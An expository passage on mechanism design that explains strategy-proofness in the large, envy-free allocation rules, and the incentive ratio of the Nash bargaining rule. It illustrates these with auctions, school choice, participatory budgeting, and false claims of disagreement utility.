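In *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, Azevedo and Budish (2016) propose a single standard of approximate honesty for auctions, school places, course allocation and trade. In their model, a party's type determines its utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and each party reports a type $t$ from a finite set. The rule is anonymous, so what a party receives depends only on its own report and on how many parties made each report. Each party cares only about what it receives, not about the others' types.

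Let $\Phi^n_i(t', t_{-i})$ be what party $i$ receives, possibly a lottery, if it reports $t'$ and the others report $t_{-i}$. The party doesn't know $t_{-i}$. It believes that each of the other $n-1$ reports comes independently from a distribution $m$, so it expects

$$\phi^n(t', m) = \sum_{t_{-i}} \Pr(t_{-i} \mid m)\; \Phi^n_i(t', t_{-i}).$$

The rule is strategy-proof in the large (SP-L) if, for every $m$ that gives every possible report a positive probability and for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a group size beyond which

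$$u_t[\phi^n(t, m)] \;\ge\; u_t[\phi^n(t', m)] - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for all } t, t'.$$

In other words, the interim gain from lying tends to zero. If $\phi^n$ has a limit as $n$ grows, this is the same as requiring honesty to be exactly optimal in the limit. Azevedo and Budish call a rule that fails the test "manipulable in the large".

The randomness of the others' reports matters because if they always split evenly between two options, one more report could decide the outcome in a group of any size. When the reports are drawn independently, an exact tie becomes rare as the group grows, and a party can treat the distribution of outcomes as given, much as a small trader treats prices.

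SP-L is weaker than the usual idea of approximate strategy-proofness, which requires the ex post gain from misreporting to vanish for every set of reports by the others. A uniform-price auction, in which all winners pay the same price, shows the difference. Suppose the highest losing bid sets the price for 100 units. Ninety-nine bidders each want one unit at 10, one bidder wants two units at 10 each, and many others would pay 2. If everyone bids honestly, there are 101 bids at 10, so the price is 10 and nobody profits. If the bidder who wants two units asks for only one, the price drops to 2 and that bidder gains 8. Similar examples exist for any number of bidders, so the auction fails the ex post requirement. It satisfies SP-L because a bidder who knows only the distribution of bids is very unlikely to be in this position.

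SP-L is stronger than approximate Bayes–Nash incentive compatibility, which requires honesty to be nearly optimal only against the true distribution of reports and assumes that everyone knows it. SP-L requires honesty to be nearly optimal against every full-support distribution, so a party can be badly wrong about the others' reports and still lose little by being honest.

### Envy and influence

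Azevedo and Budish's first theorem gives a simple sufficient condition for SP-L, namely that the rule is envy-free: whatever the reports, no party would rather have what another party receives. The proof, in Azevedo and Budish's *Appendix to “Strategy-Proofness in the Large”* (2018), splits the gain from lying into two parts. Let $\hat\mu$ be the proportions in which all $n$ parties, including the liar, make each report, and let $\Phi(t \mid \hat\mu)$ be what a party reporting $t$ receives at those proportions. The interim gain for a party of type $t$ that reports $t'$ is then

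$$\underbrace{\sum_{\hat\mu}\Pr(\hat\mu\mid t)\,\big(u_t[\Phi(t'\mid\hat\mu)]-u_t[\Phi(t\mid\hat\mu)]\big)}_{\text{envy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\hat\mu}\big(\Pr(\hat\mu\mid t')-\Pr(\hat\mu\mid t)\big)\,u_t[\Phi(t'\mid\hat\mu)]}_{\text{influence}}.$$

The envy term is what the party would gain by receiving the bundle of someone who reports $t'$ while the overall proportions stay the same. The influence term is what the party would gain by changing those proportions.

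The gain from a false disagreement claim in the computing-time example can be split in this way. A party that claims an outside option worth $c$ units receives $c$ more than a party that claims nothing, which is the envy term. The claim also reduces the surplus to be shared by $c$, which lowers each party's share by $c/n$, so the influence term is $-c/n$. The sum, $c(1-1/n)$, is the gain calculated earlier, and only the influence term vanishes as $n$ grows.

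If the rule is envy-free, the envy term cannot be positive as long as at least one other party reports $t'$, and the probability that nobody does falls exponentially with $n$. To bound the influence term, Azevedo and Budish compare how likely given proportions are after each report:

$$\frac{\Pr(\hat\mu\mid t')}{\Pr(\hat\mu\mid t)} = \frac{\hat\mu(t')/\mu(t')}{\hat\mu(t)/\mu(t)},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution from which the others' reports come. If $t$ and $t'$ both turn up about as often as expected, this ratio is close to 1 and the party's report has hardly changed the probabilities. In a group of $n$, the proportions typically differ from their expected values by about $n^{-1/2}$, and much larger deviations are very unlikely. The gain from lying is therefore at most $C\,n^{-1/2+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon>0$, where the constant $C$ depends on $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$.

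Some rules break ties by lottery, and the losers may then envy the winners. Azevedo and Budish show that such a rule is still SP-L if, once the lottery numbers are known, no party envies anyone with a worse number. Before the lottery, a party can envy another type only to the extent that the other type gets good numbers more often, and in a large group both types receive nearly the same distribution of numbers. The bound is weaker for these rules, about $n^{-1/4}$.

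### Which rules pass, and what people do under them

The following table gives most of Azevedo and Budish's classification. None of these rules is exactly strategy-proof.

| Problem | Manipulable in the large | SP-L |
|---|---|---|
| Selling many identical units | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| Assigning one object to each person | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial, Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudomarket |
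| Assigning several objects to each person | Bidding points auction, Harvard Business School draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes |
| Matching two sides of a market | Priority match | Deferred acceptance |
| Trade | | Walrasian rule, double auction |

In a pay-as-bid auction, each winner pays its own bid. A bidder that values a unit at 10 and expects bids above 6 to win should bid a little over 6, even though it cannot affect that threshold. In a uniform-price auction, winners pay the market price whatever they bid, so the same bidder has no such reason to bid below 10.

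The Boston mechanism, which many cities have used to assign school places, fills each school first with the students who rank it first. The *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large”* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) gives an example with two schools, each with places for a sixth of the students. Two thirds of the students prefer school $A$ and one third prefer school $B$. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, both fill up in the first round, and a student's chance of getting the school they rank first is one in four for $A$ and one in two for $B$. So a student who prefers $A$ but values $B$ more than half as much should rank $B$ first. The student only needs to know which school is more popular, which parents often know.

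Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes avoids this problem by giving every party the same budget of artificial money. They all face the same prices, so each can afford whatever another buys and has no reason to envy the others. The Hylland–Zeckhauser pseudomarket works the same way, except that people buy chances of getting an object. Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, a version for course allocation, gives students slightly different budgets by lottery, so a student can envy only those with better lottery numbers.

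For every rule in the "manipulable in the large" column, Azevedo and Budish cite evidence that people misreport in practice and that this does harm. Studies of government securities auctions found considerable bid shading under pay-as-bid rules but negligible shading in uniform-price auctions, in some cases with as few as 13 bidders. In Boston, sophisticated parents ranked a less popular school high, while other parents used their top ranks on popular schools they had no realistic chance of getting. Some of the other parents' children received none of the schools listed. Budish and Cantillon compared students' submitted preferences with their true ones at Harvard Business School, where students took turns choosing courses. The students often misreported, sometimes in ways that did not serve their own interests, and were worse off overall than if everyone had been honest.

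This pattern supports the test, but the rules in the two columns also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not controlled. Alvin Roth, who documented the failure of priority matching in labour markets, attributed it to unstable matches, in which some pairs would rather be with each other than with their assigned partners. Azevedo and Budish attribute the same failures to incentives, but the cases they cite fit both explanations. They also describe the record of SP-L rules in practice as incomplete. Even exact strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee honest reports. A survey of American medical graduates found that some had misreported to a matching system in which honesty was their best strategy.

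Designers chose the Wharton School's course allocation system partly on these grounds. The system, which the school adopted in 2013, is based on competitive equilibrium from approximately equal incomes. The school tells students to report truthfully because each is only one of 1,600 and cannot influence the prices. Administrators had worried about how easy the old system was to manipulate, but they were not concerned that the new one is not exactly strategy-proof either.

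### Lying on the parties' behalf

If a rule fails the test, a designer can sometimes replace it with one that makes the misreports on the parties' behalf. Suppose that for each distribution of types, the original rule has an equilibrium in which the parties misreport predictably. Under the new rule that Azevedo and Budish construct, the designer asks the parties for their true types, calculates the proportion of each type, and finds the equilibrium that would arise if everyone knew those proportions. The designer then applies the original rule to the reports the parties would have made in that equilibrium.

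In a large group of honest parties, the observed proportions of types are close to the true distribution, so the outcome is close to the original rule's equilibrium outcome. If the other parties misreport their types, the new rule plays the equilibrium for the types they reported. A party's best response is then the equilibrium strategy for its own true type, which the rule plays for it if it reports honestly. The new rule is therefore SP-L, and neither the designer nor the parties need to know the distribution in advance.

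The theorem requires the equilibria to be continuous, meaning that a slight change in the assumed distribution only slightly changes what each party receives in a large group. Azevedo and Budish prove continuity for a simplified version of the Boston mechanism. Auctions can violate it, because a tiny change in bids may determine who wins a unit. For rules whose discontinuities are sufficiently isolated, Azevedo and Budish obtain a weaker result, in which the parties may receive a mixture of the outcomes for nearby distributions.

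The new rule reproduces the outcome of strategic reporting, which may be quite different from the outcome of honest reports to the original rule. Suppose the original rule is the Nash rule, applied to a single good with concave reports. Every party's best report is then linear utility, so the new rule would divide the good equally, however cautious the parties say they are. The construction is more useful when the equilibrium depends on what the parties want, as it does in school choice.

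Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that people may find such a rule hard to understand. The rule also requires each party to state how much it values each outcome relative to the others, which may be difficult even for people who have no wish to lie.

### Bargaining over a divided resource

Under the Nash rule with freely reported curvature, cautious parties envy the others. Suppose that the cautious parties have utility $\sqrt{x}$ from their share of computing time and the rest have utility $x$. Because the rule equalises $u'(x)/u(x)$, each cautious party receives half as much as each party with linear utility, for any group size and any mix of types. The gain from reporting linear utility comes from this envy, which doesn't vanish as parties join, so the rule fails SP-L.

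Neither the Nash rule nor the maximin rule is strategy-proof in the large when parties can misreport their disagreement utilities, because a party that claims $c$ more receives $c$ more, holding the proportions of reports fixed.

The Nash rule is strategy-proof in the large if every disagreement utility is zero and the arbitrator accepts only reported utilities that are concave and homogeneous of degree one, which means that doubling a party's bundle doubles its utility. Linear utilities and the utilities in the market example are of this kind. Eisenberg and Gale showed in 1959 that with linear utilities, maximizing the Nash product gives a competitive equilibrium in which all parties have the same budget. Eisenberg later extended the result to homogeneous utilities.

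The argument is short. To maximise $\sum_i \log u_i(x_i)$ with a fixed supply of each good $g$, there must be a price $p_g$ such that

$$\frac{1}{u_i(x_i)}\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ig}} = p_g$$

for every good that party $i$ receives. Multiplying by $x_{ig}$ and adding over the goods gives the cost of the party's bundle:

$$\sum_g p_g x_{ig} = \frac{1}{u_i(x_i)}\sum_g x_{ig}\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ig}} = 1.$$

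The last step uses Euler's theorem, by which the sum on the right equals $u_i(x_i)$ when $u_i$ is homogeneous of degree one. Each party therefore spends exactly 1. Because its utility is concave, the price condition also implies that it cannot buy a better bundle for that amount.

The same calculation shows why curvature gives parties a reason to misreport. For the utility $\sqrt{x}$, the bundle costs 1/2, so the Nash rule in effect gives a cautious party half the budget of a party with linear utility. A party that claims an outside option worth $c$ units has reported gain $x-c$, and its bundle costs $x/(x-c)$, which is more than 1. Reporting less curvature or a better outside option therefore amounts to asking for a larger budget. If reports must be homogeneous and claim no outside option, a party cannot do this and can report only which goods it prefers.

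With equal budgets no party envies another, so Azevedo and Budish's theorem implies that the Nash rule is SP-L for these reports. The theorem assumes an upper limit on utilities, which homogeneous utilities lack. With a fixed finite set of reports, however, what a party receives stays bounded unless some kind of report is unusually rare. In that case a party's utility can grow only in proportion to the total supply, while the probability of the case falls exponentially, so the expected gain from misreporting still tends to zero. In the market example, where the Nash rule selects the same division as trade from equal endowments, the gain fell much faster than the general bound requires.

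The theorem applies when the kinds of goods and the possible reports stay fixed while the number of parties making each report grows. It doesn't cover the earlier example, in which $n$ parties with different favourites divided $n$ goods under the Nash product. There the number of goods grew with the number of parties, and each party remained the only buyer of its favourite. No party became a price-taker, so one could still raise its utility by about a sixth by misreporting in a group of a hundred.

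The egalitarian rule that rescales reports fails SP-L even under these favourable conditions. Suppose there is one unit of each of two goods per party. A quarter of the parties value the goods at 0.9 and 0.1, a quarter at 0.8 and 0.2, and half at 0.5 each. Maximin gives the first two groups only the first good. Each party that values it at 0.9 gets 1.40 units, and each party that values it at 0.8 gets 1.57 units because it needs more to reach the same utility. In any large group, a party that values the first good at 0.9 can therefore raise its utility by 12.5 percent by reporting 0.8. The Nash product gives both kinds of party 2 units, so neither gains by imitating the other.

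### When one outcome applies to everyone

If all parties receive the same outcome, nobody can envy another party's, so the envy term is zero under any rule and only the influence term remains. By the first theorem, every anonymous rule for choosing a common outcome is therefore SP-L, including the Nash, maximin and utilitarian rules, as long as the theorem's other assumptions hold. This is an inference from the theorem. The rules that Azevedo and Budish classify all give each party its own bundle. The result doesn't extend to agreements in which the parties also pay different amounts, because a party can envy someone who pays less.

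The result concerns each party's incentive to lie, which can vanish as the number of parties grows even though the combined effect of lying stays as large as possible. Suppose that an odd number of parties choose between two policies and that the arbitrator adopts whichever policy fewer of them ask for. Whatever the others report, a party never loses by asking for the policy it dislikes, and sometimes gains. Yet the rule is SP-L, because a lie changes the outcome only if the others are evenly split. If each of the others is equally likely to ask for either policy, the chance of an even split is about 8 percent with 100 others and 0.8 percent with 10,000. If everyone lies, the arbitrator adopts the policy that the majority wants, the reverse of the honest outcome.

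Research on voting shows more precisely how quickly the incentive can vanish. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if any of three or more candidates can win, the only deterministic strategy-proof voting rule is dictatorship. It hardly helps to require that honesty be exactly optimal only for voters who believe that the other votes are independent draws from some distribution. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) proves that an anonymous rule that meets this requirement for all such beliefs and satisfies a very weak unanimity condition must be close to random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen voter decides.

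Voting rules can make the gain from misreporting small, but there are limits to how small. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) reports that Birrell and Pass found satisfactory rules when voters ignore gains of order $1/n$, but that Gibbard's impossibility result for randomised rules returns if the allowed gain falls faster than $1/n^2$. For deterministic rules and independent votes, Carroll proved a similar impossibility for gains that fall faster than $n^{-3/2}$. Rules that all pass SP-L can therefore differ in how fast the incentive to misreport vanishes, and *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives* (Carroll, 2013) compares voting rules by how fast the worst-case interim gain falls.

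For a given group, the constant in Azevedo and Budish's bound can matter more than the rate. The constant is easy to calculate when only two reports are possible. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, a party's gain from lying about a common outcome is then at most the probability of the most likely split of the others' reports. The table gives this upper limit for different numbers of other parties and different probabilities that each makes the less likely report.

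| Number of other parties | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/100 | Probability 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.040 | 0.37 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

Every column tends to zero, as SP-L requires, but a million parties may be too few to make the ceiling negligible when one of the reports is rare. If a report becomes rarer in inverse proportion to the size of the group, the ceiling stays at about 0.37. This can happen if a larger group also brings a greater variety of reports, which is why the theorem holds the set of possible reports fixed. The set of outcomes can be infinite if utilities have an upper limit and honest parties' utilities never fall below zero, so the theorem allows a continuous choice such as the frequency $p$ in the AI example. The full-support assumption excludes reports that no other party would ever make. Without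 it, a rule that responds strongly to a single unusual report could give the party that makes it the same power in a group of any size.

Independence may be the hardest assumption to satisfy in practice. If 100 parties belong to two equal blocs that always take opposite sides, a 101st party decides every majority vote, compared with at most 8 percent of votes if the others report independently. Azevedo and Budish partly relax the assumption by letting a rule distinguish between groups whose members have different distributions of types. This allows for known differences between groups such as buyers and sellers, but not for parties that coordinate their reports or react to the same news.

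## The Nash rule for a common outcome: fixed and claimed disagreement utilities

Azevedo and Budish's theorem implies that one party's incentive to lie about a common outcome vanishes in a large enough group. It gives little idea of how strong the incentive is in a particular group, or of what a party can do if it knows the other reports. Under the Nash rule, both depend mainly on how much the party gains from the agreement. The less a party gains, the more its report affects the outcome, and a party that can claim any disagreement utility can make its gain look as small as it likes.

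### How much one report counts

Suppose first that the arbitrator knows all the disagreement utilities. Let $g_i(p)$ be party $i$'s reported gain when the common outcome is $p$. The Nash rule maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains, so unless $p$ is at one end of its range,

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i'(p)}{g_i(p)} = 0.$$

Each party pushes the outcome in the direction it prefers, and the rule weights its marginal gain by $1/g_i$. A party that gains 0.01 has a hundred times the weight of a party that gains 1. Fain, Goel and Munagala (2016), in *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem*, derive the corresponding condition for cities whose residents vote on how to spend part of the budget.

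These weights determine how far a single report can move the outcome. Suppose that $m$ other parties have concave gains of at most 1, and that each of these gains changes by at least $s$ per unit of $p$. If the outcome moves by $\Delta$, the combined push of these parties changes by at least $ms^2|\Delta|$. Suppose also that the liar's true and reported gains change by at most 1 per unit of $p$. Let $\gamma$ be the smaller of its true gain at the honest outcome and its reported gain at the new one. Its push is then at most $1/\gamma$ in either case, so

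$$|\Delta| \le \frac{2}{m s^2 \gamma}.$$

If most parties care about the outcome, one report therefore moves it by an amount of order $1/(n\gamma)$. This tends to zero as $n$ grows, provided gains stay bounded away from zero. If a gain is of order $1/n$, the formula gives no useful bound.

Fain and colleagues give an example of each case. In the first, one voter values project $A$ at 1/3 and project $B$ at 2/3, while the others want only $A$. If everyone is honest, $A$ receives the whole budget. If the first voter claims to care only about $B$, then $B$ receives $1/n$ of the budget and the voter's utility rises by $1/(3n)$. In the second example, one voter values $A$ at 1/3 and $B$ at 2/3, another values them at 2/3 and 1/3, and everyone else is indifferent. With honest reports, an equal split is a Nash outcome and gives the first voter a utility of 1/2. If that voter claims to care only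 about $B$, then $B$ receives the whole budget and the voter's utility rises to 2/3, however many indifferent voters there are. Here $m$ in the formula is 1 at any group size.

A liar can rely on this only if they know that nearly everyone else is indifferent. Fain and colleagues note that the rule is still strategy-proof in the large.

In the AI example, $n-1$ parties have utility $p$ and a lone objector has utility $1-p$. The honest outcome is $p=(n-1)/n$, so the objector gains $1/n$ and has a weight of $n$, about as much as all the others combined. If its report must be concave and nonnegative, the objector cannot use this weight to gain more by lying. A concave function that decreases in $p$ and is at least 0 at $p=1$ has a push of at most $1/(1-p)$, which is the push of an honest report. The same argument applies to the other parties, so with fixed disagreement utilities, nobody in this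 example has a reason to lie.

### The limit on lying when gains cannot be negative

Parties with less extreme preferences can gain from lying, but Aziz and colleagues prove that the Nash rule has an incentive ratio of 2 for a common outcome, which means that no party can more than double its utility by lying. In their budget-division model, everyone gets utility 0 if they disagree, and the theorem holds for all utility functions that are concave, never negative and not zero everywhere.

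The proof compares three outcomes. The rule selects $p$ if party $i$ is honest and $q$ if $i$ lies, and it would select $r$ if $i$ were absent.

Since $p$ maximises the product of utilities, a move to any other outcome cannot bring the parties a positive total of percentage gains. In particular,

$$\sum_{j} \frac{u_j(q)}{u_j(p)} \le n.$$

Applying the same inequality to $r$ bounds how much party $i$'s presence can reduce the others' product of utilities. When the outcome changes from $p$ to $r$, party $i$ loses at most 100 percent of its utility, because utilities cannot be negative. The percentage gains of the other $n-1$ parties therefore add up to at most 100. Their product grows most when these gains are equal, so it grows by a factor of at most $(1+\frac{1}{n-1})^{n-1}$, which is less than $e$. This bound holds for any non-negative utility that party $i$ reports.

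At $q$, then, the others' product is at least $(1-\frac1n)^{n-1}$ times its largest possible value, and so at least that fraction of its value at $p$. The geometric mean of the $n-1$ ratios $u_j(q)/u_j(p)$ is therefore at least $1-\frac1n$. Their average is at least as large, and they add up to at least $(n-1)^2/n$. The first inequality leaves party $i$ with

$$\frac{u_i(q)}{u_i(p)} \le n - \frac{(n-1)^2}{n} = 2-\frac1n.$$

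Aziz and colleagues round $(1-\frac1n)^{n-1}$ down to $1/e$ and obtain the simpler limit of 2. The sharper limit rises slightly with the number of parties, from 1.5 for two to 1.9 for ten and 1.99 for a hundred. A party whose honest utility is $1/n$ cannot get more than $2/n$, even though its weight is very large.

The theorem extends to groups of liars. No group can more than double the utility of all its members at once, though one member could more than double its own if another accepts less.

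### Coming close to the limit

Aziz and colleagues construct an example to show that the limit of 2 cannot be improved. It has a popular project $x$ and $\ell$ smaller projects $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$. For each smaller project, one voter approves that project and $x$. Another $k+1$ voters approve only $x$, and $k$ voters approve all the smaller projects but not $x$.

With $\ell=10$ and $k=100$ there are 211 voters. If all are honest, $x$ receives 52 percent of the budget and each small project receives just under 5 percent, so the voter who approves $x$ and $y_1$ has a utility of 0.57. If this voter instead names only $y_1$, $x$ still receives 52 percent, but $y_1$ receives all the rest, and the voter's utility rises to 1.

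The hundred voters who approve every small project don't care how the money is split among those projects. Only ten voters do, and each wants a different project. The liar leaves out $x$ and so appears to get only 0.48 from the new division, while the other nine each get 0.52 from $x$ alone. The rule therefore gives the liar more weight than any of the other nine, and the remaining money goes to the liar's project. This is a less obvious form of the indifferent majority described by Fain and colleagues.

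The example is consistent with strategy-proofness in the large, which assumes that the list of possible reports stays fixed as the group grows. To bring the factor close to 2, Aziz and colleagues set $k=\ell^2$ and increase $\ell$, so the numbers of projects and voters grow together. If the eleven projects stay the same and more voters cast each ballot, the same lie soon loses its value.

| Voters casting each original ballot | Total voters | Rise in the liar's utility |
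|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 75% |
| 10 | 2,110 | 24% |
| 100 | 21,100 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 2,110,000 | 0.1% |

The incentive ratio also assumes that the liar knows every ballot, which few real voters do. In this example, that assumption matters less than the number of projects. If a second voter had also approved $x$ and $y_2$, the lie would still have raised the liar's utility from 0.52 to 0.85. The liar mainly needs to know that $x$ will receive money without the liar's vote and that few people have a particular favourite among the small projects.

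### Whether another rule would do better

Aziz and colleagues show that several large classes of rules have an incentive ratio of at least 2. One class contains every rule that satisfies average fair share, which requires that whenever all members of a group approve a common project, their average utility is at least the group's share of the electorate. Another contains every efficient rule that guarantees each group a proportional share of spending on projects its members approve, treats all voters alike and all projects alike, and gives the same outcome when projects that receive nothing are removed.

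A third class contains all rules that maximise the sum of some strictly concave function of the utilities. The Nash rule uses the logarithm. Using a power such as $u^{0.99}$ instead does not leave less room for lying, even though it is close to the plain sum, and the utilitarian rule, which maximises the plain sum, is strategy-proof with approval ballots. Suppose that three of six voters each approve project $a$ and a different pair of the projects $b$, $c$ and $d$. A fourth approves $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, and the last two approve only $e$. With honest ballots, every rule in this class gives half the budget to $a$ and half to $e$, so the fourth voter has a utility of 1/2. If the fourth voter leaves out $e$, the projects $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ receive equal shares, and the voter's utility rises to at least 3/4, and to 5/6 under the Nash rule.

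The same construction with any even number $n\ge4$ of voters and $n/2+2$ projects gives a factor of $2-2/n$ under the Nash rule, which is $1/n$ below the limit of $2-1/n$. So in the worst case, a larger group does not protect against lying if the number of projects grows too.

A designer can lower the ratio by mixing the Nash division with an equal division among all projects. With ten projects and a weight of 1/11 on the Nash division, Aziz and colleagues put the ratio between 6/5 and 4/3. But ten elevenths of the budget is then split equally, regardless of the votes.

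### How much voters could gain in simulated elections

Worst cases may be rare, so Aziz and colleagues also simulated elections with ten projects and between 10 and 100 voters, drawing 1,000 sets of ballots for each number of voters. They used three models. In the first, each voter approves each project independently with probability 0.3. In the second, voters and projects are placed randomly in a ball, and voters approve nearby projects. In the third, voters rank the projects similarly and approve a random number from the top of their rankings.

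Besides the Nash and maximin rules, they tested two rules that let each voter control $1/n$ of the budget. The maximum payment rule gives the project with the most approvals all its supporters' money, removes those supporters and repeats. The fair utilitarian rule also handles projects one after another, but increases the weight of voters whose money it has not yet spent. Under both rules, the worst-case incentive ratio grows in proportion to the number of voters. For 100 voters, the table gives the average factor by which the most successful liar could multiply their utility and, in brackets, the share of elections in which somebody could gain by lying.

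| Rule | Independent approvals | Random positions | Similar rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.12 (100%) | 1.18 (100%) | 1.11 (100%) |
| Maximin | 1.74 (97%) | 1.74 (100%) | 1.73 (99%) |
| Fair utilitarian | 1.17 (92%) | 1.14 (75%) | 1.10 (70%) |
| Maximum payment | 2.52 (99%) | 1.79 (89%) | 1.29 (90%) |

Under the Nash rule, somebody could almost always gain by lying, but not by much. The largest factor in any simulated election was 1.64, compared with 3.61 for maximin, 7 for the fair utilitarian rule and 37 for the maximum payment rule. As the number of voters rose from 10 to 100, the average factor for the Nash rule fell from 1.20 to 1.12 with independent approvals and from 1.18 to 1.11 with similar rankings, but rose from 1.15 to 1.18 with random positions. For the other three rules, the average factor was higher with 100 voters than with 10 in every model.

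These figures probably overstate what an ordinary voter could gain. They describe the voter best placed to gain by lying in each election, who knows all the ballots, and a larger group has more voters who could be in that position. The simulations also stop at 100 voters, because finding the best lie in one election can require applying the rule about 100,000 times.

### Claimed disagreement utilities

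All of these results assume that everyone gets 0 without an agreement and that no report goes below 0. Now let the objector in the AI example claim that it would get $c$ if the talks failed, although the truth is 0. The rule maximises $p^{\,n-1}(1-c-p)$, which gives

$$p = (1-c)\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The objector's true utility is $1-p$, so it rises from $1/n$ to $1/n + c(1-1/n)$. The table shows the effect of claiming $c=0.5$.

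| Number of parties | Objector's utility, honest | Objector's utility, claiming 0.5 | Total loss to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 499 |

With a thousand parties, the objector multiplies its utility by 500 by making one unverified claim. Its gain of $c(1-1/n)$ is the same as the gain from claiming a false outside option in the computing-time example, but here every other party loses as much as the liar gains.

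A claim has this effect because it acts as a veto. The Nash rule never selects an outcome that a party reports as worse than disagreement, so a claim of $c$ excludes every $p$ above $1-c$. The other 999 parties' wishes affect only the choice among the remaining outcomes.

A single objector keeps its veto even when many others object. Suppose that 10 of 100 parties object, so that the honest outcome is 0.9 and each objector has a utility of 0.1. If one objector claims a disagreement utility of 0.05, the outcome falls only to 0.89, but a claim of 0.5 lowers it to 0.49. With 1,000 objectors among 10,000 parties, the smaller claim has almost no effect, while the larger one still lowers the outcome to just below 0.5. In a large group, a claim matters if it exceeds the utility the party would have received without it.

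The Nash rule can still be strategy-proof in the large with such claims, because under that standard others might make any possible claim. In a big enough group, someone else will almost certainly have made the highest one, so one more party gains nothing by repeating it. This removes the incentive to lie, but the outcome depends on the most extreme claim in the group, whether or not it is true.

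Extreme claims on both sides can also prevent any agreement. Suppose half the parties want a high $p$ and half a low one, and each independently claims a disagreement utility above 0.5 with probability 1 percent. If at least one party on each side makes such a claim, no value of $p$ satisfies everyone. The probability of this is 0.2 percent with 10 parties, 16 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 1,000.

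### Exaggerated losses

A party can make the same false claim without mentioning its outside option. Suppose that the objector values having an agreement at 1 and loses $p$ from the requests that the system grants. If it exaggerates this loss $k$-fold, its reported gain is

$$1-kp = k\left[(1-p)-\left(1-\frac1k\right)\right].$$

The factor $k$ in front doesn't affect the outcome the Nash rule selects. The rest of the expression is the gain of a party that reports its losses honestly but claims a disagreement utility of $c=1-1/k$. Doubling the reported losses therefore has the same effect as claiming a disagreement utility of 0.5, and multiplying them by ten has the same effect as claiming 0.9.

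The limit of 2 does not apply to such reports because $1-kp$ is negative for every $p$ above $1/k$. The proof relied on a party losing at most 100 percent of its utility when the outcome moves to the one the others would choose alone. An objector among 1,000 parties that claims a disagreement utility of 0.5 reports a gain of 0.0005 at the selected outcome and $-0.5$ at $p=1$, so its reported loss from moving to $p=1$ is about 100,000 percent. By the theorem, a party with a non-negative report cannot reduce the others' product of utilities below $1/e$ of its best value, but this objector reduces it to roughly $2^{-999}/e$.

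*Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*, a forum post on the two-party case, argues that a party that knows the other's utility can obtain any outcome that the rule would select between the other party and some possible partner. Under the Nash rule, these are all the outcomes that both prefer to disagreement. In the AI example, the objector can obtain any $p$ between 0 and the honest outcome by choosing $c$, whatever the size of the group.

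### Measuring the baseline or capping claims

If the arbitrator measures each party's disagreement utility instead of asking for it, a party can't invent an outside offer. It can still exaggerate its losses, since $1-kp$ is compatible with a disagreement utility of 0. To make the limit of 2 apply, the arbitrator must also forbid parties from reporting a negative gain from any outcome under discussion.

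This requirement suits negotiations in which every option is better for everyone than no agreement. In other negotiations, it prevents parties from honestly reporting that some options are worse for them than no agreement. An objector whose true gain is $1-2p$ could do no better than report $1-p$. With 1,000 parties, the rule would then select $p=0.999$, which would leave this party 0.998 worse off than with no agreement. The arbitrator could remove such outcomes in advance, but only if it knew which ones they were. Under the outside option principle, which van Damme and Lang attribute to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, options a party could not credibly take are irrelevant. Applying this principle requires the same kind of knowledge.

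When the baseline is measured, parties also have a reason to change it. Nash analysed this in 1953 with a "threat game", in which two players first choose what they will do if the talks fail and then receive the Nash outcome calculated from those choices. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that a player can end up worse off in this game than in an ordinary equilibrium without bargaining. For markets, *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* notes that the incentive ratio can tend to infinity even if participants can manipulate the outcome only by destroying part of what they own.

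If the arbitrator cannot measure disagreement utilities, it can set a cap $C$ on claims and apply the same cap to exaggerated losses. The objector then gains at most $C(1-1/n)$, but this gain does not shrink as parties join. The cap would have to be at most $1/(n-1)$, or about 0.001 for 1,000 parties, to keep the objector from more than doubling its utility. A cap that low would give little protection to anyone with a good outside option.

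In the computing-time example, lies at the cap cancelled out if everyone told them, but with a common outcome they don't. If all 1,000 parties claim 0.2, the rule selects $p$ from the range between 0.2 and 0.8, and $p$ falls from 0.999 to 0.799. The lone objector gains 0.2 and each of the others loses 0.2. A cap therefore guarantees a minority of any size a utility of $C$. Some people may want such a guarantee, but it would be simpler to write it into the rule.

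### Adding a constant

A party's weight of $1/g_i$ grows without limit as its gain approaches zero. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (2018) deals with this sensitivity by using a "smooth" Nash rule, which adds a constant $s$ inside the logarithm:

$$\max_p \sum_i \log\big(g_i(p)+s\big).$$

*On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (2021) describes work by Fluschnik and colleagues that uses the same idea with $s=1$. If reported gains cannot be negative, no party's weight exceeds $1/s$, so the influence of one report is of order $1/(ns)$, even for a party that gains almost nothing.

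The price is that small minorities lose their protection. In the AI example with honest reports, the smooth rule gives

$$p = \frac{n-1}{n} + s\,\frac{n-2}{n},$$

or 1 if this is larger. With $s=0.01$, the objector gets nothing once there are 102 parties or more. The constant prevents a small gain from carrying a large weight, so it has this effect whether the small gain is real or invented.

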